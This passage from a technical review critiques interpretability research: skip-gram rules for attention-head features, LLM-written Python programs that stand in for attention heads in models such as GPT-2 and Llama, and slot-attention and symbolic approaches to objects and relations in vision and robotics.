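Friedman and colleagues trained a separate sparse autoencoder on the output of each of the 144 heads and sampled 100 features from each. For every feature, they collected the passages that activated it most strongly and an equal number of random passages in which it was inactive. The main text gives 100 of each, split into two sets, and the appendix gives 150 of each, split into three. Either way, about 50 of each remained for the final test.

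They measured precision (the share of "active" predictions that were right), recall (the share of active examples that the rule found) and F1, which combines the two. Longer lists had higher recall. Ranking by gradients gave higher recall with fewer pairs than ranking by weights, but lower precision. Average F1 rose from around 0.1 with the shortest lists to around 0.8 in the best case. It was generally lower in later layers, which also needed more pairs.

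An F1 of 0.8 is only 0.13 higher than a rule would get by always predicting "active". Half the examples were active, so that rule would have a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of 0.67. A skip-gram rule's F1 is evidence that the rule has captured something only if it is above 0.67.

According to the abstract, around 100 skip-gram rules describe a majority of features well. The results support this claim only loosely, because they are averages over many features, with no cut-off for "well" and no count of the features that reach it. A list of 100 rules is also a lot to read for one feature out of the 2,048 available for each head.

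The balanced test also understates the share of a rule's detections that would be false alarms on ordinary text. Suppose a feature is active at one position in 100, and its rule detects 80 per cent of those positions but also fires at 5 per cent of the others. The rule's precision would be 94 per cent on a balanced test but 14 per cent on ordinary text, where inactive positions are far more common.

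Random inactive passages are also easy to reject. Few of them will contain "If" and "then" in the right order with the feature off, and passages like that could show that the rule is too broad. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge this bias. They took the test passages from the same data they had used to train the sparse autoencoders, so the results don't show how well the rules work on unfamiliar kinds of text, where the simplified bracket networks had diverged from their originals.

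Kissane and colleagues applied a stricter test to a hand-written rule for a feature in a two-layer language model. The feature predicts "board" when a word that "board" followed earlier appears again, as in "blackboard ... black". They searched a million tokens of text and found 68 places where the pattern was present but the feature was off. In many of these, another word was even more likely to come next. The rule failed mainly where patterns competed, and a list of skip-grams cannot express that competition.

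### What "active or not" leaves out

Friedman and colleagues counted a feature as active if its activation was above zero, however slightly. This makes the results easy to interpret but discards the strength of the activation, which affects how much the feature influences later layers. The loss is clearest for counting. One first-layer feature responds to the word "games", and its highest activation in four of the passages they print roughly follows the number of times the word appears:

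| Passage | Times "games" appears | Highest activation |
|---|---|---|
| On girls and video games | 4 | 0.79 |
| On bugs in old games | 3 | 0.63 |
| On games for smartwatches | 2 | 0.58 |
| On a team's record in close games | 2 | 0.51 |

All four passages look the same after conversion to "active or not", so a skip-gram rule would get all of them right without using the count. Four passages are weak evidence for a counting rule, and Friedman and colleagues give only a few examples of such rules and do not estimate how common they are.

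The test passages make this problem worse because the active ones were chosen for having the highest activations. They include few weak activations, where a rule is most likely to mispredict whether the feature is on.

### How common distractors are

To look for absence rules, Friedman and colleagues took the best pair for each output feature and searched for a third feature that the query attends to more strongly than the key, and that has a negative value score. They give several figures for how often this happens, which measure different things:

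| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Over a quarter | Features in the first layer with a distractor |
| Over a third | Skip-gram features with a distractor, apparently also in the first layer |
| A majority | Skip-gram features with a distractor, across all layers |
| 5 to 25 per cent | Passages matching the skip-gram that also contain the distractor |

The first two figures are compatible, since any share over a third is also over a quarter, though giving both is odd. The third is higher because distractors become more common in later layers. The first three figures describe the weights, and only the last is about actual text.

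A distractor is easy to find in the weights because the search covers 24,576 features and any negative value score is enough. If only three features had a higher attention score than the key, and each had an even chance of a negative value score, the probability that at least one would qualify would be seven in eight. The 5 to 25 per cent figure is therefore a better guide to how often a distractor is present when a skip-gram rule applies in practice, although it also depends on which single distractor was chosen.

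One first-layer feature shows how a distractor can work with almost no negative value. It is active at the end of web addresses, following the rule `[://] ... [com]`, but not if the address contains "twitter":

| Key feature | Value score | Attention score with "com" |
|---|---|---|
| :// | 0.119 | 0.079 |
| twitter | −0.007 | 0.097 |

"twitter" reduces the output mainly by drawing attention away from "://", since its own value score is close to zero. The gap between their attention scores is only 0.018, but the head multiplies each score by the activations of both features. If all the activations were 10, the gap would become 1.8, and "twitter" would get about six times as much attention as "://".

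Friedman and colleagues tested whether distractors have an effect by adding the distracting word to the start of passages that matched a first-layer skip-gram. Adding three copies of the word lowered the average activation from a little under 0.5 to about 0.3. The distractors weakened the features but usually didn't switch them off, so "↛" overstates the effect. Any extra word takes some attention, so a comparison with unrelated words would show how much of the drop is due to the distractor.

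Distractors also let attention do things that no list of skip-grams can. Imagine strings that start with A or B, continue with C or D and end in Q. The next letter is T after ACQ and BDQ, and F after ADQ and BCQ. Each early letter leads to T half the time, so adding up separate clues from the two letters cannot give the answer. Two heads in one layer can produce the right letter. The first attends to B if it is present and adds nothing, so B turns off the head's rules for C and D. If B is absent, the head attends to C or D and adds T for C or F for D. The second head is turned off by A in the same way, and otherwise adds F for C or T for D.

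### Why later layers are harder

In the first layer, each input feature corresponds closely to particular tokens, so a reader can check a rule against the text. In later layers, the input features come from earlier heads and per-position networks. A second-layer rule can be rewritten in terms of tokens by replacing each feature with its own list of rules, which gives longer patterns such as `[a] ... [b] ... [c] → d`. Friedman and colleagues note that this is possible for a transformer with only attention layers. GPT-2 also has per-position networks, so a description that ignores them is incomplete.

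*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) examined a head in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, a larger model than GPT-2. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, the head attended strongly from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated "a". An earlier head had copied information about Zambia to the position of that "a", and the later head was apparently responding to the mismatch between the two countries. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced the attention from 0.87 to 0.08. A rule of the form `[a] ... [Ivory]` would describe the attention in this passage but not explain it.

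The longer patterns don't fully explain the lower scores, because Friedman and colleagues tested each layer's rules on its input features, not on tokens. They suggest that the features may be a poor fit. Their method also assumes that one key feature both attracts the attention and promotes the output. A head that responds to a preceding adjective could attend based on position and copy based on meaning, so no single feature would rank highly on both scores. An attention score also sums over many pairs, so a pair with a negative score can cancel the pair in the rule.

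Other ways of choosing the parts might suit attention better. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) directly splits the space where a head compares queries with keys into small, interpretable components.

### Tracing attention on a single prompt

In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) use the same expansion to explain why a head attends where it does in one particular text. They list the pairs of features that contribute most to an attention score, and keep the bias and error terms that Friedman and colleagues drop. They then change some of those features inside the model and observe the effect.

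For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow. Kamath and colleagues found one group of heads that attends from the colour to "banana" when the two match, and another that does so when they do not match. The pair "yellow" and "banana" raises the attention score in the first group and lowers it in the second. Weakening a "yellow" feature and strengthening a "red" one in the queries of these heads changed the answer to "No".

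This is stronger evidence about the mechanism than a prediction of whether a feature is active. Friedman and colleagues changed the input text but did not replace a head with their rules, whereas Hayes and colleagues replace heads with Python programs. However, Kamath and colleagues explain one prompt at a time and do not expect a head to play the same role everywhere.

Luger and colleagues give an example in which explaining individual cases did not reveal the rule. Claude 3.5 Haiku splits each year from 1000 to 1999 into two tokens, so 1776 becomes "1" and "776", and one head attends from the second token to the first. The features involved in individual examples suggested that the head did this for every year in the range, but when Luger and colleagues tried the years in turn, it attended strongly only up to 1986.

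Competition between positions is also hard to analyse with the single-prompt method. Kamath and colleagues can list the negative contributions at every position but have to search by hand for those that matter. Luger and colleagues examine one pair of tokens at a time, so they cannot detect a head that attends to one thing if it is present and otherwise to another. Absence rules describe this behaviour, but so far only for the strongest pair of each feature, and how much they would improve the predictions has not been measured.

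## Python programs that stand in for attention heads in language models

Hayes and colleagues describe whole attention heads instead of single features. For each head, another language model writes a short Python program that takes only the text, not the network's internal states, and returns a full set of attention weights. These weights can replace the head's own while the model runs. The models kept working after many such replacements, but many of the heads that are easiest to imitate contribute so little that deleting them has almost the same effect as replacing them.

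### Grammatical relations in BERT

Attempts to describe whole heads go back to *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019), which treated each of BERT's 144 heads as a simple classifier. Given a word, the classifier picks whichever other word receives the largest attention weight. The paper checked these picks against newspaper sentences labelled with grammatical relations. The table compares the best head for each relation with a baseline that always picks the word at a fixed distance, such as one place to the right.

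| Relation | Best head (%) | Fixed distance (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Determiner to its noun | 94.3 | 51.7 |
| Direct object to its verb | 86.8 | 40.0 |
| Passive auxiliary to its verb | 82.5 | 40.5 |
| Subject to its verb | 58.5 | 45.5 |
| Noun to the noun it modifies | 70.4 | 70.2 |
| All relations together | 34.5 | 26.3 |

Although nobody trained BERT on grammar, one of its heads links objects to their verbs quite reliably. No single head comes close to parsing a whole sentence. Htut, Phang and colleagues (2019), in *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*, also found heads that specialise in particular syntactic relations, but none that works as a general parser. They warned that attention weights may not reveal much of what such models know about syntax.

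These scores cover only a small part of what a head does. The score for direct objects counts only words that are direct objects, but in the same head, words other than nouns mostly attend to a separator token at the end of a passage. Clark and colleagues suspected that heads attend to separators to avoid having an effect when their function does not apply, and found that small changes to the attention on separators hardly affected BERT's output.

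They did not intervene on the heads to see whether BERT uses the relations. They replied to Jain and Wallace that they wanted to know what the model had learned, so a head that tracks a relation is worth finding even if predictions don't always depend on it. That is fair for a study of learned knowledge, but it doesn't show what the head contributes. A program has to predict the weights for every word, including those outside the relation, and researchers can test it inside the model.

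### Writing a program for each head

Hayes and colleagues first run a model on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and record the attention weights of every head. They keep the strongest 2.5 per cent and list them in a prompt as pairs of tokens with their weights. One prompt, for a head in GPT-2's first layer, includes the text "He followed me everywhere!" Lily said with a smile. Almost every token in it gives itself between 0.96 and 1 of its attention. A minimal program for such a head would be

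```
def predict_attention_map(sentence):
    tokens = gpt2_tokenize(sentence)
    return tokens, np.eye(len(tokens))
```

The last line returns a table with 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere, so each token attends only to itself. Programs can also use spaCy and NLTK, two language-processing toolkits, to find parts of speech or grammatical relations, which lets them express rules such as "attend from each object to its verb".

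The researchers run each program and measure the Jensen–Shannon distance between its weights and the head's. Code that does not run gets the worst possible score. The researchers then give the language model examples where its program did best and worst, and the model revises the program once. The version that fits better on held-out texts goes into the library.

The library has 1,664 programs, one for each head in BERT-base (144), GPT-2 small (144), TinyLlama (704) and Llama-3B (672). They came from fewer than 4,000 candidates and cost about $150, or nine cents per head. Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, wrote the programs in the final library. A newer model or more than one round of revision might well produce better ones.

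### The overlap measure

To report how well a program fits, Hayes and colleagues use the overlap between the head's weights *A* and the program's weights *Â*:

$$\mathrm{overlap}(A,\hat{A})=\frac{\sum_{i,j}\min(A_{ij},\hat{A}_{ij})}{\sum_{i,j}\max(A_{ij},\hat{A}_{ij})}$$

Here *i* is the position that attends and *j* the position it attends to. Suppose that the third word of a text divides its attention as follows:

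| | "The" | "cat" | "sat" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Program | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Smaller weight | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| Larger weight | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1.2 |

The overlap is 0.8/1.2, or 67 per cent, although the two rows agree on 80 per cent of the attention. Both rows sum to one, so the larger weights add up to 2 minus the sum of the smaller ones. If the head and the program share a fraction *m* of the attention, the overlap is *m*/(2 − *m*). An overlap of 79 per cent means they share about 88 per cent of the attention.

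The same formula gives the score of the simplest program, which always attends to the first token. The program scores 67 per cent for a head that gives that token 80 per cent of its attention on average, and 90 per cent for a head that gives it 95 per cent.

### How well the programs fit

Each head has an *intended* program, written from its own attention patterns. Hayes and colleagues also try every other program written for the same model and call the one with the highest overlap the *best* program. All the figures in this table are means over heads:

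| Model | Best program, main text (%) | Best program, appendix (%) | Intended program, appendix (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 69 | 61 | 46 |
| TinyLlama | 74 | 67 | 28 |
| Llama-3B | 79 | – | – |

The 70 per cent in the paper's abstract is a median, so it isn't directly comparable with these means. The two sets of means for GPT-2 and TinyLlama differ by seven or eight points. BERT's heads fit worst, which Hayes and colleagues attribute to BERT attending in both directions. A substantial fraction of heads across the models score below 60 per cent.

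The best program for a head was written for a different head in 95.8 per cent of cases for GPT-2 and 99.9 per cent for TinyLlama. Assigning TinyLlama's 704 programs at random would give about the same figure as the second. A head's own program may still fit it nearly as well as the best one, because if fifty programs are nearly identical, its own will seldom rank first. Hayes and colleagues take the result to mean that some programs are general enough to describe many heads. The drop in fit from 67 to 28 per cent is a more serious problem, because someone who wanted an explanation of one TinyLlama head, and had no library to search, would typically get a program that described it poorly.

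Choosing programs from a library also makes the effect of model size harder to judge. Hayes and colleagues suggest that larger models are easier to describe because each head has a narrower role. But in the appendix figures, the intended programs fit TinyLlama much worse than GPT-2. The best programs may fit TinyLlama better partly because it has 704 to choose from, while GPT-2 has 144. The number of programs can't explain the further rise for Llama-3B, which has slightly fewer than TinyLlama. The appendix also describes Llama-3B's scores as generally moderate compared with GPT-2's, which is hard to reconcile with Llama-3B's higher mean.

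Stronger attention to the first token could be another reason. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, predicted that larger models would attend to it more, and found that they did in the Llama 3.1 family. On a typical prompt, the largest Llama 3.1 model directed almost 80 per cent of its attention to the first token. A program that always attends to the first token would therefore average roughly two thirds overlap with that model's attention, close to what the best programs achieve on GPT-2. However, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, compared five model families and found a clear increase with size in only one.

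Hayes and colleagues compared their programs with attention to a random token, attention to one random position throughout the text, and equal attention to all permitted positions. Their programs clearly beat all three, but a one-line program that always attends to the first token would also beat these baselines on many heads. They did not include that program among their baselines.

### Replacing heads in the running model

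The researchers replaced the heads' weights in the model with the programs' weights, starting with the heads where the overlap was highest. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. Replacing 25 per cent of the heads with programs raised perplexity by 16 per cent, whereas replacing only 5 per cent of TinyLlama's heads with a simple positional pattern raised it by over 1,000 per cent. Programs with higher overlap raised perplexity less, with a rank correlation stronger than 0.9 in every model.

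These texts came from TinyStories, as did the ones used to write the programs, so Hayes and colleagues also tested the models on six multiple-choice benchmarks covering science, everyday physical knowledge, social situations, and cause and effect. They report that replacing up to 30 or 40 per cent of heads did not significantly reduce accuracy. Each result rests on 200 questions, so the tests could miss a drop of several points. GPT-2 also scores not far above chance on the harder benchmarks, so its accuracy has little room to fall.

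As a control, they gave each replaced head a random program from the wrong category. They had sorted the library into six categories, such as programs that attend to the first token and programs based on syntax. With 25 per cent of heads replaced, average accuracy over three runs was close to guessing:

| Benchmark | Guessing (%) | GPT-2 (%) | TinyLlama (%) | Llama-3B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 25 | 26.8 | 28.7 | 27.7 |
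| PIQA | 50 | 56.3 | 48.0 | 48.3 |
| SciQ | 25 | 38.5 | 25.5 | 32.3 |
| ARC-Easy | 25 | 31.0 | 25.5 | 25.7 |
| Social IQA | 33 | 37.0 | 36.2 | 36.8 |
| COPA | 50 | 52.7 | 55.3 | 52.3 |

The models therefore do not work with just any program. The average patterns of some categories still overlapped by more than the 40 per cent limit set by Hayes and colleagues, so some "wrong" programs may have been partly right. That would make the control milder than intended.

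But a wrong program can do more harm than removing the head. If a head normally adds almost nothing, a program that directs it to nouns and verbs makes it copy irrelevant information at full strength. The model then fails because of the added noise, and the right program looks good only because it adds so little. Setting the head's output to zero is a stricter control. When Hayes and colleagues did this, deleting the easiest heads at first had nearly the same effect as replacing them in two of the models. In those models, the early part of the replacement curve is not evidence that the programs reproduce what the heads do.

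### Heads that rest on the first token

Many of the best-fitting programs attend mainly to the first token, a pattern called an attention sink. Gu and colleagues found that 77 per cent of heads in GPT2-XL, a larger version of GPT-2 small, give the first token more than 30 per cent of their attention on average. The figure is 99 per cent in a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters.

Softmax weights have to sum to one, so a head with nothing to contribute must still put its attention somewhere. The first token is a convenient place because its value vector is usually very small, as both Gu and colleagues and Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024), in *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, observed. This explains why replacing and deleting such heads can look the same. Suppose, using single numbers for simplicity, that the first token has a value of 0.05 and every other token a value of 1:

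| | Attention on first token | Attention elsewhere | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original head | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.145 |
| "Always the first token" | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.050 |
| Deleted head | – | – | 0.000 |

The program overlaps with the head by 82 per cent, but its output is closer to that of the deleted head than to the original, because it has lost the 10 per cent of attention that supplied most of the output.

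Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, measured how many heads a model can do without. They deleted the heads that attended most to the first token in Llama-3.2-3B, the Llama model that Hayes and colleagues used, choosing the heads afresh for each input. Deleting 8.3 per cent of heads kept accuracy on MMLU, a broad exam for language models, within 1 per cent of the original. Replacing the same share of heads with programs would be evidence for the programs only if it preserved accuracy better than deletion did.

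Attention to the first token doesn't prove that a head is idle, though. When Sandoval-Segura and colleagues chose heads by this pattern, they could delete only 4.6 per cent on average across 14 models. Other measures raised the average to 12.2 per cent, and the most reliable of these was the size of a head's output relative to others in its layer. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* notes that the first token may matter even when many of the heads attending to it do not, and that removing it can substantially degrade models trained to rely on it.

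A head may also attend to the first token at most positions and still be important. Barbero and colleagues describe a head in Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the preceding token when it is an apostrophe, and to the first token otherwise. The apostrophe has the largest value vector and the first token the smallest, so the head has a strong effect only in the rare apostrophe case. If that case arose at one position in 50, a program that always attended to the first token would still have an overlap of about 96 per cent.

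The texts used to write the program may not contain the rare case at all. Guo and colleagues found a head in Llama 2 that attends mostly to the first token when the model reads Wikipedia but becomes active on GitHub code. Deleting the head hardly affects predictions on Wikipedia text but clearly worsens them on code. A program based on children's stories could easily represent this head as doing nothing, and none of the six benchmarks tests code.

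Hayes and colleagues anticipate some of these objections. They point out that their broad categories hide differences between heads, since many heads mainly attend to the first token but occasionally do something else. That is probably true, but the average overlap hardly depends on whether a program gets the occasional behaviour right. They also acknowledge that many high-scoring programs are simple, and that the slight improvements in question answering after a few replacements may resemble the effect of pruning unneeded heads.

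Their other reply is that they want to explain every head, including those that don't affect predictions. They cite Li and colleagues' finding that attention patterns can predict how a network will generalise even when the patterns don't cause that generalisation. This is a good reason to describe such heads, but a replacement test can't confirm the descriptions.

The correlation between overlap and harm has a similar weakness. It pools different heads, so it could arise partly because the heads with the simplest patterns are also the least important. A more informative test would take heads whose deletion harms the model and measure how much of that harm the program prevents. If deleting a head raised perplexity by 10 per cent and replacing it with the program raised perplexity by 2 per cent, the program would account for about four fifths of the head's effect.

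### Why a matching pattern need not reveal the mechanism

A program of this kind describes where a head attends but not what it copies. The model still computes the value vectors from its own internal states, and the program's weights only determine how to mix them. If two heads both attended to the previous token, but one copied its spelling and the other its grammatical role, the same program would fit both perfectly. Hayes and colleagues suggest that their method almost completely captures the role of up to 30 or 40 per cent of heads, but at best it captures half of that role, because it leaves out what the heads copy. The selectors and aggregates that Huang and colleagues extract from smaller networks include both halves.

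A program can also match a head's attention weights while computing them differently. The head uses states from earlier layers, while the program uses the text and sometimes spaCy's analysis of its grammar. spaCy's parser is itself a trained neural network, so the Python code may be short only because the parser handles the difficult part of the computation. Even a perfect match doesn't show whether the language model contains anything like that parse.

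Several rules may also predict the same attention pattern on simple text. In "the big dog", a head that attends from "dog" to "big" could be following a rule that selects the previous token, an adjective, or any word that describes the noun. Children's stories contain many short phrases where these rules give the same result, and fewer long sentences where they would differ. One could test the candidate rules on sentences where their predictions differ, such as "the dog, which was big", and then replace the head on the same sentences. The programs make this test easy because each one produces definite weights for any new text.

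## Discrete objects and relations from attention in vision and robotics

Text reaches a language model already divided into tokens, so the Python programs that replace attention heads can refer to words directly. Images have no such units, so a rule like "both balls are red" is useful only once a network has grouped the pixels into balls. Researchers have used attention both to group pixels this way and to represent relations between objects that another system has already located.

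The resulting symbols may match concepts that people use, such as "ball" or "on top of", and rules built from the symbols may match what the system computes. These two kinds of match are easy to confuse, but neither guarantees the other. For example, one system classified 98 per cent of poker hands correctly but identified all the cards in only 32 per cent of the images.

### How slots compete for an image

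Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues (2020), in *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention*, introduced a form of attention that can divide an image into objects without any labelled examples. It uses a set of vectors called slots, each meant to represent one object. A convolutional network, a common type of image-processing network, first turns the image into a grid of feature vectors, one for each location. The slots start as random vectors drawn from a single learned distribution. Each round of slot attention then has three steps:

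1. Every location gets a score with every slot, computed from a key and a query as in a transformer. A softmax turns each location's scores into shares that add up to 1 across the slots.
2. Each slot takes a weighted average of the values at all locations, with its shares as the weights.
3. A small recurrent network combines this average with the slot's previous vector to produce the new one.

Locatello and colleagues used three rounds. If *m*<sub>ij</sub> is the score of location *i* with slot *j*, the share *a*<sub>ij</sub> and the weight *w*<sub>ij</sub> in the slot's average are

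$$a_{ij}=\frac{e^{m_{ij}}}{\sum_{\text{slots } k} e^{m_{ik}}},\qquad w_{ij}=\frac{a_{ij}}{\sum_{\text{locations } l} a_{lj}}$$

In slot attention, softmax normalises each input location's weights across the slots, so a larger weight for one slot leaves less for the others. The slots therefore compete for locations, which discourages them from all describing the same object. An ordinary attention head instead normalises each position's weights across the places it draws on, so any number of positions can draw heavily on the same place.

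The slots need a random start because they all share the same learned parameters, so two slots that began as identical vectors would receive identical shares and stay identical in every round. Shared parameters also let any slot hold any object and researchers change the number of slots after training. Locatello and colleagues trained with 7 slots on scenes of up to 6 objects, then used 11 slots on scenes of up to 10.

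During training, another network turns each slot into a picture and a mask that shows where the picture applies. It combines these into a full image, and training reduces the difference between that image and the original. On three collections of simple artificial scenes, the groups of pixels matched the true objects with scores of 98.8, 91.3 and 99.5, where 100 is a perfect match and 0 is what chance would give. The scores ignore the background, and the 99.5 excludes one outlying run.

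### When a slot is not an object

The shares are still graded, so turning them into discrete objects means assigning each location to the slot with the largest share. Suppose two objects touch at location 3, and two slots divide four locations like this:

| Location | Share of slot A | Share of slot B | Assigned to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | A |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.10 | A |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.45 | A |
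| 4 | 0.10 | 0.90 | B |

Location 3 now belongs wholly to object A, but in the network it has more influence on slot B than on slot A. Slot A's shares add up to 2.5, so location 3 supplies 0.55/2.5, or 22 per cent, of its average. Slot B's shares add up to 1.5, so location 3 supplies 0.45/1.5, or 30 per cent. After discretisation it would supply a third of slot A's average and none of slot B's. A rule that uses the original vector for "object B" therefore depends partly on a location that the discrete mask assigns to object A.

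Splitting or merging objects causes larger errors. For example, the rule "the image contains two red objects" wrongly applies to a picture of one red ball if slot A holds the top half of the ball and slot B the bottom half. The rule wrongly fails on a picture of two red balls if a single slot holds both. Attention can divide the scene in the wrong places even when it is nearly discrete. In both examples, every location might give 0.99 of its weight to one slot, so taking the largest share would change almost nothing.

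Spies, Russo and Shanahan (2022), in *Sparse Relational Reasoning with Object-Centric Representations*, measured how much imperfect slots reduce accuracy. They gave a relational reasoning network either slots from slot attention or correct descriptions of every object. On a puzzle that requires all six shapes in the image, accuracy was 59 per cent with the learned slots, 85 per cent with the correct descriptions, and 74 per cent with ordinary image features that were not divided into objects. They attribute the low accuracy with slots partly to slot attention often missing objects.

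### Correct poker hands from misnamed cards

A slot that holds exactly one object still needs a name. In *Neurosymbolic Object-Centric Learning with Distant Supervision*, Colamonaco, Debot and Marra (2025) built a system that uses a single label per image to learn both how to separate objects into slots and how to name them. For each slot, a network estimates the probability that it contains an object and the probability of each class. A logic program then adds up the probabilities of all the combinations that would produce a given label. The rules match the computation by design because Colamonaco and colleagues wrote the program and the system runs it, but nothing guarantees that the symbols' names match what the slots contain.

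In Colamonaco and colleagues' poker task, each training image shows one to four cards of five possible ranks and is labelled only with the type of hand, such as a pair. The system classified 97.9 per cent of test hands correctly but identified every card correctly in only 32.0 per cent of images. The researchers explain that their rules depend only on whether cards have the same rank. If the network swaps the labels for kings and queens, a pair of kings still counts as a pair, so training on hand types alone does not penalise the swap. When the researchers labelled the cards in a random 1 per cent of the training images, the share of images with every card correct rose to 99.6 per cent.

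The same thing happened with images of handwritten digits labelled only with their sum. When Colamonaco and colleagues used the original version of slot attention instead of their usual newer variant, the system got 71.7 per cent of sums right on new combinations of digits but identified everything correctly in only 5.7 per cent of images. Reading 2 and 3 as 1 and 4 leaves the sum unchanged, as does mistaking an empty slot for a zero. Slots spread over several regions tended to get a low probability of being an object, so the system could recognise some bad slots.

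### From slots to lookup tables

*Object-Centric Differentiable Logic Networks for Abstract Visual Reasoning* (Eren, Ezquerro and Özdenizci, 2026) presents SLOT-DWN, a system that turns slots into true-or-false values and learns rules over those values. It solves visual puzzles such as choosing the shape that completes a pattern. Its slot attention is pretrained to reconstruct images and then frozen. The system drops slots that attend to almost nothing and sorts the rest from top to bottom, then left to right.

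Each slot is a list of 64 numbers. SLOT-DWN compares every number with five thresholds taken from the training data and records a 1 for each threshold it exceeds. This gives 320 bits per object. A lookup table then compares each bit of one object with the same bit of another. If the thresholds for one number were −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, and the tables had learned to test for equality, two objects with values of 0.3 and 0.6 would give

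| | Above −1 | Above −0.5 | Above 0 | Above 0.5 | Above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object A (0.3) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Object B (0.6) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Same? | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Close values differ in few bits and distant ones in many, although 0.49 and 0.51 differ in one bit while 0.01 and 0.49 have identical bits. Each table has four entries, one for each combination of two bits, so it can learn any of 16 functions, including "same". The system applies the same set of tables to every pair of objects.

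Each further table takes four of the resulting bits as input, so it has 16 entries. Which four bits it takes is learned during training. To answer a puzzle, SLOT-DWN tries each candidate answer, counts the 1s that the last tables return, and picks the candidate with the highest count.

The bits are predicates in the logician's sense, but they don't correspond to words like "red" or "square". Before applying the thresholds, Eren and colleagues normalise each number across the objects in the image, so each bit describes an object relative to the others. The same shape can therefore have different bits in different images. To find out what the bits contain, they trained a simple classifier to predict from them which attribute a puzzle's rule involved. On unfamiliar shapes, it was right for at least 98 per cent of rules about size or shade, but only 45 per cent of rules about shape and 40 per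 cent of rules about rotation. Guessing among the four attributes would be right 25 per cent of the time.

### Boolean relations compared with soft ones

SLOT-DWN's reasoning is Boolean from the start of training, so there is no soft version of the model whose accuracy could be measured before discretisation. Eren and colleagues train the tables by estimating how the output would change if the input bits were different, and adjusting the entries accordingly. The closest available comparison is with models that use slots but keep their relations graded.

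One of these is OCRA, from *Systematic Visual Reasoning through Object-Centric Relational Abstraction* (Webb, Mondal and Cohen, 2023). OCRA applies a learned transformation to the feature vectors of two slots and takes their dot product to get one number for how the objects are related. A transformer then extracts patterns from these numbers. Slot-Abstractor, a later model, replaces that transformer with layers designed to handle several relations at once. The table gives accuracy in per cent. For the first four tasks, the models were trained on puzzles with only five shapes and tested on puzzles with 95 others.

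| Task | SLOT-DWN | OCRA | Slot-Abstractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same or different | 98.59 | 87.95 | – |
| Pair with the same relation | 88.49 | 85.31 | – |
| Missing member of a set | 84.43 | 86.42 | – |
| Completing a pattern | 91.45 | 92.80 | – |
| Matrix with one rule, familiar shapes | 94.42 | 98.27 | 99.53 |
| Matrix with one rule, new shapes | 83.81 | 87.54 | 92.27 |
| Matrix with three rules, familiar shapes | 80.27 | 84.80 | 88.27 |
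| Matrix with three rules, new shapes | 70.35 | 76.87 | 78.33 |

The Boolean model did best on tasks that require detecting sameness from few examples. When Eren and colleagues trained on only four shapes and left out some of their arrangements in the missing-member task, the Boolean model reached 57.85 per cent, while OCRA fell to 27.44, barely above guessing. The soft models did better on the matrices, where several attributes can change at once. Eren and colleagues suspect that the Boolean model struggles to combine rules because it compares only matching bits. But the models differ in many other ways, so the gap of up to eight points doesn't measure the effect of discretisation.

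The tables describe exactly how SLOT-DWN reasons, but a person cannot easily use them as an explanation. A puzzle with six objects has 15 pairs and therefore 4,800 comparison bits, and the next layer has at least 1,024 tables. The contents of the comparison tables also may not matter much. Eren and colleagues trained classifiers to tell from the bits whether a puzzle's rule ran along rows, columns or a diagonal. On new shapes, their accuracy was 64.7 per cent before the comparison, 72.4 after the learned tables and 70.4 after tables with random contents. Most of the improvement therefore comes from comparing matching bits, and learning the tables' contents adds only two points. Learning made a bigger difference in the next layer, where accuracy was 80.3 per cent with learned tables and 65.8 with random ones.

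Two other tests are weaker evidence that the model learned real rules than Eren and colleagues suggest. In the first, they marked a randomly chosen answer as correct, and accuracy fell to 23.81 per cent, but no model could do better than about 25 per cent on that task. In the second, they reversed the matching task so that the right answer was the pair with the other relation, and accuracy hardly changed. With only two candidates, this swaps the right and wrong answers, and a model that relied on a shortcut could swap them too.

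Spies and colleagues compared soft relations with symbolic ones more directly. They trained a network that uses attention to pick out objects and then computes relations between them, replaced the part that computes the relations with decision trees, and measured how much accuracy fell. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, here about the features of two objects. Training the network to use fewer features made the drop in accuracy smaller and produced smaller trees, but the trees still had many branches and were hard to interpret. Making the attention hard had little consistent effect, which Spies and colleagues attributed to soft attention becoming almost hard by the end of training.

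Accuracy can fall only slightly even when the trees describe the network poorly. Some of the networks with learned slots scored around 53 per cent on true-or-false puzzles, so replacing their relations with nonsense would lower their accuracy by only about three points. Counting how often the trees and the network give the same answer would avoid this problem.

### Attention weights as relations

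In all these systems, attention finds the objects and another component compares them. *Discovering Predictive Relational Object Symbols with Symbolic Attentive Layers* (Ahmetoglu, Celik and colleagues, 2023) instead uses the attention weights as the relations. A simulated robot arm picks up a block and releases it on or beside another, and a network learns to predict how each of two to four blocks will move. The network receives the type and position of every block, so it doesn't have to find the blocks in an image.

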